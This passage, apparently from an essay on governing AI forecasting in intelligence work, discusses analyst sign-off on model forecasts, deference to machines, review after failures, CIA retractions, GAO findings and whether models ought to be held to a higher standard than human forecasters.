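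Having an analyst sign each forecast is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to defer to machines. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Analysts may also lack time, since spending ten minutes on each of 200 country forecasts a month would take about 33 hours. The signature could then mainly shift blame from the firm that built the system to a junior employee. It is worth more if the analyst has time to investigate and the authority to reject the forecast.

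#### Review after failures

An inquiry can find causes that routine checks don't look for, and it can change how a whole profession works. For example, the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate led to the law behind Directive 203.

Reviews usually follow visible failures. A missed war leads to hearings, but a false alarm that closes some clinics rarely prompts any questions. Forecasters who expect questions only about misses will learn to warn too often. An agency could correct this by reviewing a random sample of forecasts each year, including those that seemed to turn out well.

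The choice of reviewer matters too. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised for falling short of analytic standards, including independence from politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out of hundreds. This may be the kind of review the standards call for or a way to punish unwelcome conclusions, and outsiders can't tell which without reading the products.

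Reviews also need an institution that lasts long enough to learn from them. *State Department* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the bureau running the Instability Monitoring and Analysis Platform had set no targets for 8 of its 25 performance measures, including how often people viewed the platform. Views would not have measured the platform's accuracy. After the department abolished the bureau in 2025, GAO closed its recommendations as no longer valid.

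### The double-standard objection

An analyst could fairly object that nobody ever demanded all this of human forecasters, and historically that is mostly true. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but half a century later analysts still mostly use words like "likely". *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the agencies struggled between 2010 and 2020 to bring crowd forecasts into their analysis.

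There are good reasons, however, to hold a model to a higher standard than an analyst. An analyst's error usually stays in one agency, while a popular model can repeat the same error in several governments. A model is also much easier to test. An agency can ask it the same question a hundred times, or ask again with the country's name or one article removed, whereas an analyst who has already answered will remember the first answer.

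The objection is a better argument for scoring analysts than for excusing models. Tetlock's study showed that scoring experts is feasible. An agency that scores only its model can't know when its staff should overrule it. Accountability may also be easier with a mediocre model that has a complete public record than with an expert whose hunches nobody writes down.
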